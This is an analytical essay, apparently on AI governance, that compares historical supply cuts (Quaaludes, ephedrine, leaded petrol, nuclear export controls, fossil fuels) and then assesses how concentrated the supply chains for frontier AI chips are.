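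Lawful American production of methaqualone, the drug in Quaaludes, was about seven tons a year. Gene Haislip, then a senior DEA official, told Frontline that agents had seized at least that much in three or four weeks, which meant that much of the supply had to be coming from elsewhere. Traffickers in Colombia were pressing counterfeit tablets, but nobody there made the powder. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* describes Haislip's trip to the Colombian port of Barranquilla in August 1980. Shipping documents from the docks eventually led him to Hungary.

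Haislip took his evidence to the Hungarian government. Three days later it announced that it would stop exporting methaqualone and promised to recall a shipment already sent to Switzerland. He then found suppliers in West Germany, Austria and China, and persuaded those governments to stop the trade too. In the United States, the DEA lowered the production quota each year until it reached zero in 1981, according to the history blog Points. In 1984 President Reagan signed a law banning the prescription version. By then Quaaludes had almost disappeared from the American market.

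Only four foreign governments had to agree to the cut, and they had little to lose. Most of the methaqualone powder went to traffickers, so a government that protected its factories would have been defending a criminal trade. Traffickers also found the powder hard to replace. NBC Bay Area's *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* describes methaqualone as harder to make than methamphetamine.

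Haislip ran the campaign, so he had reason to credit it with the result. Doctors were already turning to other sleeping pills because of Quaalude's reputation, and the American ban came at about the same time as the foreign ones. Nobody has separated these effects. Users could also switch to other sedatives, so the end of Quaaludes doesn't prove that fewer people misused sedatives.

Illegal producers in South Africa and India kept making methaqualone. In the United States, the DEA later found three kilograms, enough for 6,000 doses, at a laboratory in Emeryville, California, while investigating a ring that sold pills to wealthy customers for up to $35 each. Since illegal laboratories can make the drug, the difficulty of making it probably does not fully explain why the American market has stayed so small for four decades. Weak demand is likely part of the reason.

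### The attempt to repeat the success with ephedrine

Most illegal methamphetamine makers in the 1980s used ephedrine or the closely related pseudoephedrine. Only large industrial plants could produce these chemicals. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a summary of an investigation by The Oregonian, reports that nine factories worldwide made them. Haislip therefore expected the method that had worked for methaqualone to work again.

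But ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had many lawful users, because drug companies put them in cold and allergy medicines. Steve Suo, who led The Oregonian's investigation, says in Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic* that cold medicines were worth an estimated $3 billion to the American industry. Allan Rexinger, who lobbied for the drug companies, told PBS that they felt the DEA was treating them "just like a Colombian drug lord". To save his bill, Haislip agreed to exempt finished medicines, so the law Congress passed in 1988 controlled the bulk powder but not the tablets.

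At first the law seemed to work. Haislip recalls that traffickers on the West Coast tried to burgle suppliers, that a kilogram of ephedrine sold for nearly as much as a kilogram of cocaine, and that deaths and injuries from methamphetamine fell sharply. But by about 1992, customs officers were finding ephedrine powder coming in from Mexico. In March 1994 an officer in Dallas found 3.4 tonnes of it, bound for Mexico City, in the cargo of a flight from Switzerland. Investigators then learned that brokers had shipped 70 tonnes to Mexico, with India and the Czech Republic among the main sources.

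The DEA again asked foreign governments for help. The Swiss, Czech and Indian governments cooperated closely, according to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs. Correctional News reports that officials blocked or seized about 200 tons over 18 months. Traffickers increasingly turned to the exempt tablets. Haislip describes a Florida firm whose customers asked it to leave out the binder that held the tablets together, because the binder made the ephedrine harder to use.

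### The supply shock of 1995

A 1993 law extended controls to ephedrine tablets and let the DEA withdraw a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine American methamphetamine makers used. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes from three companies between May and December.

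*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the closures to measure the effects of a cut in supply. These effects are normally hard to measure because police often step up enforcement when drug use is rising, so more enforcement can coincide with more harm. The 1995 closures were sudden and very large, and their date is known, so Dobkin and Nicosia could compare the months before and after, mainly in California, using records of drug purchases, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests.

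| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
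| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent. The Oregonian claimed that crime fell as addiction did, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit from action against two companies, though far from a halt. It may also be close to the most that such a cut can achieve, because *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) ranks the 1995 shock among the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. The paper also warns that estimates from a single event are a poor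 guide to how long an effect would last under other conditions. Still, the changes were so large and fast that coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the initial fall.

### How methamphetamine makers replaced ephedrine

Dobkin and colleagues describe a series of federal laws that each pushed methamphetamine makers towards a source that was still unregulated. After controls on powder and then on ephedrine tablets, the makers switched to pseudoephedrine tablets. Congress restricted large sales of those in 1996 but exempted blister packs, which the makers then bought. Haislip complains that Congress also gave companies a year to adjust to new pseudoephedrine rules, which gave traffickers the same time to adjust. Later they bought tablets in Canada, where the law was weak, and probably found new suppliers of powder in Asia.

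Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had such laws with states that did not. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent and American production by about 25 per cent. Yet the quality-adjusted price of methamphetamine did not rise, and workplace and hospital drug tests showed no significant change in use. Imports from Mexico increased at around the same time and seem to have replaced almost all of the lost production.

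Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine in the late 2000s, and producers there turned to phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), which they could make from several other industrial chemicals. American producers had used P2P until the US government restricted it in 1980, which was one reason they switched to ephedrine. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s.

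Frontline's account suggests that the authorities could have beaten methamphetamine if the drug industry had not weakened the controls. This is plausible for the early 1990s, when the DEA might have closed off powder and tablets together. But even with complete control of all nine factories, the cut in supply would probably have lasted only until traffickers returned to P2P.

Controls can also change who runs a market without shrinking it. In the Czech Republic, many small producers made methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became increasingly involved after the government regulated the ingredients, and that poisonings did not clearly fall.

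### Leaded petrol

From the 1920s, oil refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites unevenly. The exhaust spread lead, which damages children's brains and raises the risk of heart disease in adults. Several companies once made the additive, but by the early 2000s the main remaining producer was Octel, later renamed Innospec, whose plant was at Ellesmere Port in England.

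This concentration came after the bans on leaded petrol, so it does not explain why the fuel was phased out. From 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded fuel because lead would ruin their catalytic converters. Japan stopped selling leaded petrol in the 1980s, and the United States and the European Union had largely banned it for cars by 2000. As the market shrank, most producers left it.

Britain banned general sales of leaded petrol at the start of 2000 but let Innospec, the last large producer of the lead additive, keep exporting it from its British factory. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that involved bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Having a single supplier therefore did not help the campaign against lead while that supplier wanted to keep selling and its government allowed it to.

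More than a hundred countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme and its partners began a campaign to end it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped within about four years. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded aviation fuel.

National bans were the main reason countries stopped using leaded petrol, and they succeeded because refiners could replace the lead additive for a few cents a litre. Drivers could keep their cars and fill them with different fuel. Governments and refiners made the change, so more than a billion people switched fuels without having to agree to it. The phase-out took about four decades because each government decided separately. Britain could perhaps have ended it sooner by closing the Ellesmere Port plant around 2000, but other companies knew how to make the additive,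 and some might have started again while so many countries were still buying.

### Nuclear supplier controls

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group added controls on dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

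In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that each dual-use good on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He contrasts this with the supply chain for advanced AI chips, where many stages have only one to three companies.

A weapons programme needs many different goods, so denying it a single item made by six companies could delay it. But the group let the makers keep selling to ordinary factories as long as they refused suspicious customers, so a buyer using a front company had to fool only one maker. If each maker independently had a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, a buyer who tried them all would have a 47 per cent chance of success with 6 makers and a 99.8 per cent chance with 59.

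A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a determined buyer could get round the controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, and knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan's agents then ordered parts from European companies, often ones that export lists did not yet cover. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

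Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. To fill the Libyan order, it commissioned parts from a factory in Malaysia, which the controls did not reach because Malaysia was not a member of the suppliers' group. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying the parts to Libya, and that December Libya gave up its weapons programme.

The controls probably delayed both Pakistan and Libya, but only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Pakistan had a lasting motive, since India already had the bomb, and it kept looking until it found what it needed. Libya had been buying from Khan's network for several years and was still far from a working weapon when its government decided that better relations with the West mattered more. A delay prevents a country from getting the bomb if the country loses interest before it finds another supplier.

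Since India's test, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Many people in the 1960s expected far more countries to build them. But alliances, treaty commitments and cost also discouraged governments, and nobody can say how many more would have built a bomb if suppliers had sold to everyone.

### Substitutes, lawful users and time

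| Case | Suppliers | What governments cut off | What replaced it | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone | Factories in four foreign countries | Exports of powder, then prescriptions | Very little in the United States | About 40 years so far |
| Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 1995 | Two firms with over half of the illegal supply | Both firms | Other medicines and imports, later P2P | 4 to 18 months |
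| Lead additive | One main maker by the early 2000s | Sales of leaded petrol, one country at a time | Unleaded petrol | Permanent so far, after decades of separate bans |
| Nuclear dual-use goods | 6 to 59 makers for each item | Sales to suspicious buyers | Unlisted parts and a new factory | Probably years, though no one has measured it |

The number of suppliers does not predict how long the effect lasted. Nine factories could have been few enough to control, but methamphetamine makers kept producing the drug by finding other ways to get the same chemicals and then a way to do without them. Substitutes helped the ban on leaded petrol, as they had with CFCs, because they replaced the harmful product itself and removed the reason to use it.

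Lawful uses made supplies harder to cut off. The makers of cold medicines had the money and the motive to weaken the law, whereas methaqualone had few lawful customers left to defend it. Lawful trade also made illegal buyers harder to detect, as with machine tools and cold remedies.

None of the cases clearly shows a supply cut lasting decades while buyers still wanted the product. Methaqualone comes closest, but demand for it was already weakening. Where demand persisted, the cut lasted until buyers found or built another source. This took months for methamphetamine, whose makers could switch to tablets already on sale, and apparently years for centrifuges.

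### Which cases history records

Four cases are a small sample, and all of them involve an input that few companies made, so they cannot show how often governments and scientists hold back a technology that has no chokepoint. Grace lists valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

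Anyone with the right training and an ordinary laboratory could attempt some of this work, so laws and professional norms must account for much of the restraint. Grace's list is, by her own account, a set of guesses, and most of its entries are slowdowns rather than halts. It is still evidence against the idea that a halt always needs a chokepoint.

Other examples may be missing from the record. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. His examples include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. He also notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear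 weapons programmes they began or considered.

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more study. Some may not be restraint at all. For instance, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also much worse than petrol engines.

The choice of cases may also make supply cuts look less effective than they are. Governments rarely cut off an input when demand for the product is already falling, so most attempts happen when demand is strong and a cut is least likely to last. On the other hand, officials have more reason to publicise a success like Haislip's than a failure.

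The forgotten cases of restraint may not be a good guide to AI. Maas observes that several of the abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He considers these features weaker or absent in AI, which makes restraint less likely.

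## Why greenhouse gas emissions are hard to stop although few firms extract the fuel

Most of the technologies in Maas's collection never became part of daily life, so few people lost anything when governments dropped them. By contrast, billions of people depend on coal, oil and gas, or on electricity generated from them, to travel, heat their homes, cook and build, even though a few dozen producers extract most of the fuel.

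### Emissions from daily life

World greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 53.2 billion tonnes in 2024, according to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*. This total includes methane and other gases, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) that would cause the same warming. CO₂ from fossil fuels came to about 38.6 billion tonnes, nearly three quarters of the total.

Industry caused 34 per cent of emissions in 2019, farming and other land use 22 per cent, buildings 16 per cent and transport 15 per cent, according to the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Most of the rest came from extracting and processing fuel. These figures count emissions from power stations towards whoever uses the electricity. Cement alone accounted for 6 per cent of emissions in 2024, according to the Transition Pathway Initiative's *Latest Carbon Performance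 data for cement now available* (2026).

Some greenhouse gas emissions would continue even if nobody burned fossil fuel. Heating limestone to make cement releases CO₂ whatever the heat source, and cattle produce methane as they digest.

A government could not bargain with all these people one by one. An official who spent ten minutes persuading each of a billion drivers would need about 90,000 years of full-time work, and someone would then have to check that each driver complied. Many users also cannot afford to replace their equipment early. Even if every new car were electric starting now, replacing the existing fleet would take at least fifteen years at the current rate of production. Boilers and power stations often last longer than cars.

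Governments therefore try to change the choices that all users face. A fuel tax raises the price for every driver, although the government may collect it from only a few refiners and importers. An efficiency standard applies to car makers and affects drivers when they next buy a car. Subsidies and research grants make cleaner equipment cheaper.

According to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, carbon prices have been hard to enact, and the trading schemes meant to create them often have large loopholes. More progress has come from a mixture of standards, subsidies, rebates and research. Prices also have limits because people often neglect improvements, such as insulation, that would save them money. A tax can also make a government dependent on revenue from what it is trying to reduce. Officials at a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, raised this problem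 about petrol taxes, according to Allan and Jones's *Summary of the High-Level Segment of the First Conference on Transitioning Away* (2026).

### The producers behind the emissions

InfluenceMap, a think tank, runs the Carbon Majors database, which attributes emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. The 166 active producers it covered in 2024 accounted for 80 per cent of the world's CO₂ from fossil fuels and cement. Thirty-two companies accounted for more than half, down from 38 five years earlier. Mergers and growth in the largest companies' own output both contributed to this increase in concentration.

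Of the 166 producers, 70 are state-owned companies, which account for 53 per cent of global fossil and cement CO₂, and 94 are investor-owned companies, which account for 24 per cent. The other two are national industries that the database treats as single producers. The ten largest companies are all state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco with 4.3 per cent of the global total. ExxonMobil, the largest investor-owned company, has 1.6 per cent. The Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions* counts 17 of the top 20 producers as state-owned, while InfluenceMap counts 16. The difference is probably due to China's cement industry, which is in the top 20 but is not a single company.

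Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel they bought, so these figures do not show that 32 companies could end half of the world's emissions. A company could end the rest of its emissions by itself, for instance by repairing methane leaks or no longer burning off unwanted gas. If it stopped selling fuel, its customers would look for another seller. Someone could also trace the same CO₂ to the driver who burned the petrol or to the maker of the car.

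The Carbon Majors database is more useful for deciding who should pay, because a company can owe compensation for emissions it could not have prevented alone. A New York law requires fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion for climate damage, and InfluenceMap reports that the data helped shape such laws.

State ownership makes it easier to identify who could order a company to stop extracting fuel, but that person often has a reason not to, because the finance ministry may rely on fuel sales to pay for schools and hospitals. At Santa Marta, Ghana's delegate described fossil fuels as deeply tied to the revenues that fund essential services. Other participants said that credit rating agencies had downgraded countries for announcing plans to phase down production.

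### How much of a cut other suppliers replace

When a group of producers cuts its output of a fuel, other suppliers may replace a share of the cut, called leakage. The higher the leakage, the less the group can reduce the fuel's use. Leakage can be analysed using elasticities, which give the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose suppliers outside the group hold a share s of the market. For each 1 per cent rise in price, they produce h per cent more fuel and buyers use e per cent less, so h is the elasticity of their supply and e is the elasticity of demand.

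When the group cuts its output, the price rises by some small percentage, p. Each outside supplier produces hp per cent more, which adds shp per cent to the market. Buyers use ep per cent less. The price stops rising when these two responses together equal the cut:

cut = shp + ep

The share of the cut that outside suppliers replace is therefore

leakage = shp / (shp + ep) = sh / (sh + e)

Take a market of 100 units in which the group cuts its output by 5 units, with h at 0.8 and e at 0.4.

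| | Outsiders supply 50% of the market | Outsiders supply 5% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Extra output from outsiders | 2.5 units | 0.45 units |
| Fall in fuel use | 2.5 units | 4.55 units |
| Leakage | 50% | 9% |
| Change in the group's revenue | −4% | +6% |
| Change in outsiders' revenue | +12% | +21% |

*Author's arithmetic from the formula, with invented elasticities.*

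Concentration matters because it lets a small group control nearly the whole market and so keep s low. The formula does not include the number of companies in the group, so one company with 95 per cent of the market would face the same leakage as fifty companies that together hold 95 per cent, though the fifty would have more trouble agreeing. If a company with only 5 per cent of the market cut its output alone, its rivals would offset 66 per cent of the cut.

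Leakage also depends on how easily buyers can do without the fuel. If e were 0.1 instead of 0.4, outsiders with half the market would replace 80 per cent of the cut. If good substitutes raised e to 1.2, they would replace only 25 per cent.

The formula works for small cuts in a single world market. After a large cut, outside suppliers might run out of capacity, or the high price might attract new producers. Coal, oil and gas have separate markets, so the 32 largest companies' combined share of emissions does not show how much of each market they control.

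Cuts in demand also cause leakage, because when one group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) points out that critics raise leakage far more often against limits on extraction than against limits on use. It shows that a group of countries can avoid both kinds of leakage by cutting production and consumption by the same number of barrels, because the price then stays the same.

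The 57 countries at Santa Marta produced about a fifth of the world's fossil fuel and used about a third. With the elasticities above, leakage would offset 62 per cent of a cut in their production alone and 25 per cent of a cut in their consumption alone. It would offset almost none of equal cuts in both, even though most producers would be outside the group.

### Proposals to limit extraction

In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad argued that countries wanting to protect the climate should buy fossil fuel deposits abroad and leave them in the ground. The most useful purchases would be deposits that outsiders would open if the price rose slightly, because their owners' response makes h large. If such purchases reduced h from 0.8 to 0.2, leakage in the example with half the market outside would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. The buyers would have to trust each foreign government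 not to reopen a deposit after taking the money, and owners would charge more once they knew how badly the buyers wanted the deposits closed.

In a 2019 *Science* article, nine Norwegian economists, including Harstad and Geir Asheim, proposed a treaty among producers. In their summary for Atlas of Science, *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply-side climate policies*, they argue that the treaty would complement the Paris Agreement, which works mainly by reducing demand. Limits on extraction would reduce leakage. They would also lead people to expect higher fuel prices and so invest more in clean technology, even in countries without a climate policy.

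They also describe the treaty as insurance against the failure of the Paris Agreement. If the agreement succeeds, demand will fall so far that companies would leave many deposits untouched anyway, so promising to do so will cost producers little. If it fails, the promise will be expensive for them but will prevent much of the damage.

Their most surprising argument is that fuel producers might support such a treaty, since they would earn more on the fuel they still sold. Judging by the table, this depends on how much of the market the members control. If they control half, their revenue falls by 4 per cent, although their profit could still rise if the fuel they left in the ground was expensive to extract. If they control 95 per cent, their revenue rises by 6 per cent. Outsiders gain more either way, without giving anything up, so each producer would prefer the others to sign. Olson found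 the same difficulty among firms that agree to restrict output.

Asheim and his colleagues accept that fuel importers would resist, and they don't think every producer has to take part. They suggest that rich producers start by banning exploration in places such as the Arctic, then invite other countries to make pledges. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad, 2026) adds a reason for limiting both supply and demand. Limits on demand alone make fuel cheaper, which increases what a country gains by leaving the treaty. A treaty that balances the two kinds of limits is more likely to last.

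Another objection is that producers who expect demand to weaken may extract their fuel sooner, while it still fetches a good price. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox. *Supply‐ versus Demand‐Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* finds that a believable promise of future limits on supply delays foreign emissions instead. But governments have so far struggled even to discuss such a promise.

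Campaigners have also proposed a Fossil Fuel Treaty that would bind governments to phase out production. Prest notes that producers may be cheaper to monitor than consumers because there are fewer of them. Most governments own the rights to the fuel under their land, so they could restrict extraction without persuading private owners. The main obstacle is the revenue governments would lose by doing so.

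### The talks of 2025 and 2026

At the UN's COP30 climate summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, 88 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, according to IISD's *COP 30 Outcome*. InfluenceMap names Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India among the countries that blocked it. At the time, governments planned to produce over 120 per cent more fossil fuel in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

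Colombia and the Netherlands chose whom to invite to the Santa Marta conference the following April, and they left out countries that were likely to block progress. The participants set up a scientific panel and three programmes of work but negotiated no limits on production. Panama, Malawi and Ghana called for a Fossil Fuel Treaty, but other governments objected that it would take too long, weaken the Paris Agreement or drive producing countries away. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Conference* (2026) claims that 80 per cent of the "sectors" taking part wanted an international mechanism to manage a phase-out. That figure is weak evidence of what governments would sign, because the sectors included campaign groups, trade unions and academics.

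Brazil published its own roadmap in early November 2026. It is voluntary, and Brazilian officials said they were not asking anyone to negotiate over it, according to The New Arab's *Ahead of COP31, Brazil offers a global fossil fuel exit plan* (2026). It does not call for any country to stop producing now and leaves most supply cuts until 2031–2033, according to Exame's *Brasil entrega ao mundo o mapa dos fósseis* (2026). Five days before the roadmap's release, Brazil's state oil company announced another discovery near the mouth of the Amazon.

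Later that month, governments at the COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, failed to agree on an overall deal. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Others blamed the EU. Chatterjee and Kung write in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its faults. Sources in the summit presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

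Nearly 200 countries decide by consensus at UN climate summits, so any one of them can block a deal (The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). A treaty among a few large producers would avoid the consensus rule. But Saudi Arabia and Russia, which resisted even a voluntary roadmap, would have to join to limit how much non-members offset the treaty's cuts by producing more.

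Around 80 countries signed a separate pledge in Antalya, aiming for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. Governments can more easily accept a pledge to build something their citizens can use than a promise to leave oil in the ground.

### Cheap solar power and batteries

Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in the early 2020s, according to Second Thoughts. The research firm BloombergNEF reports that battery pack prices fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Once a clean product is cheaper, even people who don't care about the climate have a reason to buy it. Delegates at Santa Marta from some poorer countries described households and businesses installing rooftop solar panels without subsidies, and no one had to negotiate an agreement with them or check that they kept it.

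Governments still played a large part in this. They paid for research and subsidised early buyers, and one country could do so without waiting for the rest. The lower prices then helped buyers everywhere, including in countries that had refused to limit their emissions.

Cheap clean energy has not yet reduced the world's total emissions. Global renewable capacity was 5,149 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 16 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Brazil wraps up COP30 with fossil fuel, forest roadmaps*. But Brazil's roadmap notes that most of the recent growth met new demand for energy and did not replace fossil fuel. Fossil CO₂ emissions rose by 1.3 per cent in 2024 to a record high, though they would probably have risen faster without the new solar and wind power.

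Some fuel users will also be slower to switch than others. A speaker from the Energy Transitions Commission, an industry-backed group, told the Santa Marta conference that electrification could displace 75 per cent of fossil fuel demand. It would not remove the CO₂ that cement makers release from limestone, or the methane from cattle. As clean energy reduces demand, the price of fuel may fall, which encourages the remaining users to burn more. Limits on extraction could prevent this, so they can work alongside the expansion of clean energy.

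### The number of actors and the cost of doing without fuel

Some obstacles to halting fossil fuel extraction come from the number of producers, and others come from dependence on the fuel. If one company owned every oil well, gas field and coal mine, no competitor could replace its output, inspectors would have only one company to watch, and a halt would not need the consent of Saudi Arabia, Russia and dozens of other producers. But closing the wells and mines would still leave people unable to drive to work or heat their homes, and the company's owner would still lose an enormous income.

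Emissions would be easier to stop if every use of fossil fuel had a cheap substitute. There would still be as many drivers, farmers and builders, but they would switch for their own benefit as their equipment wore out, much as drivers switched to unleaded petrol. Producers would still lose income and might lobby to slow the change, but they would have more trouble keeping their customers.

In 2026 a war involving the United States, Israel and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. Brazil's roadmap calls it the largest disruption in the oil market's history, and importing countries had to ration fuel. The Marshall Islands government closed at 3 p.m. every day to save energy. Importers told the Santa Marta conference that they had rushed to find other supplies of fossil fuel, while exporters saw a chance to increase their market share.

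A planned halt would give people more time to prepare than a war does. Even so, the closure shows that blocking one narrow passage can cut off a great deal of fuel without reducing demand for it. It also gave importers a stronger reason to look for substitutes. Selwin Hart, the UN Secretary-General's special adviser on climate action, told the conference that three quarters of the world's people rely on imported energy.

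## How concentrated frontier AI development is today

Some inputs to frontier AI have only one source, unlike the oil that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which comes from many producers in several countries. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors inside them. Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated, with many companies holding them.

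### From mirrors to finished wafers

ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers are already asking about deliveries in 2030, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML's *Strategic report* says the company has 5,100 suppliers, so a competitor would have to recreate much more than one factory.

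Fabs need many other machines. In Lin's data from about 2021, two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, made all the electrochemical coating tools, which deposit thin films on silicon wafers. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before printing. The American and Japanese governments could therefore also withhold equipment that new fabs need.

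Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a 44 per cent share for 2026, but uses a wider definition of the market that includes companies making chips to their own designs. Neither figure is for AI chips alone. The Chinese firm SMIC's share of revenue, 5.4 per cent, is close to Samsung's 5.9 per cent, but much of SMIC's recent growth came from parts for computers and other consumer goods. Lin notes that SMIC has used older printing machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which are several generations behind the newest.

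TSMC now leads more in volume than in technology. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. If TSMC's fabs closed, Samsung and Intel would need to replace only part of its output to keep AI chips in production. They would have to give AI designers priority over phone makers, and the designers would have to adapt their chips to a different fab. TSMC's fabs are therefore a weaker chokepoint than its market share suggests, though it is uncertain whether Samsung and Intel have enough suitable capacity.

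### Memory and packaging

Three firms make high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung only 15. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Samsung was also the first to complete validation of the next generation of this memory, while technical problems delayed SK Hynix. Buyers can evidently switch suppliers within about a year, if the new supplier has memory to sell.

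Epoch AI describes all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. China's CXMT had 9 per cent of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint's figures do not list CXMT among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

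Packaging joins the logic chip to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The leading AI chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS, since ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Rivals trying to match TSMC would also face shortages, which have spread to production equipment and packaging materials, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

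Epoch AI's post on components estimates that the four American designers take 80 to 85 per cent of the output of TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines. Another Epoch AI estimate puts their 2025 share at over 90 per cent by value. A government that closed these lines would therefore mostly stop AI chips, while closing TSMC's fabs would also stop most of the world's new phones. Few industries outside AI would have a reason to defend CoWoS the way makers of cold medicines defended ephedrine.

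### Chip designers and data centres

Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei design alternatives. Nvidia depends on other firms to make its chips, so if it stopped designing them, its American competitors could bid for the memory and packaging it had reserved. Customers would have to rewrite some software, and the competitors would need time to produce more chips, but they would not have to build a chip factory.

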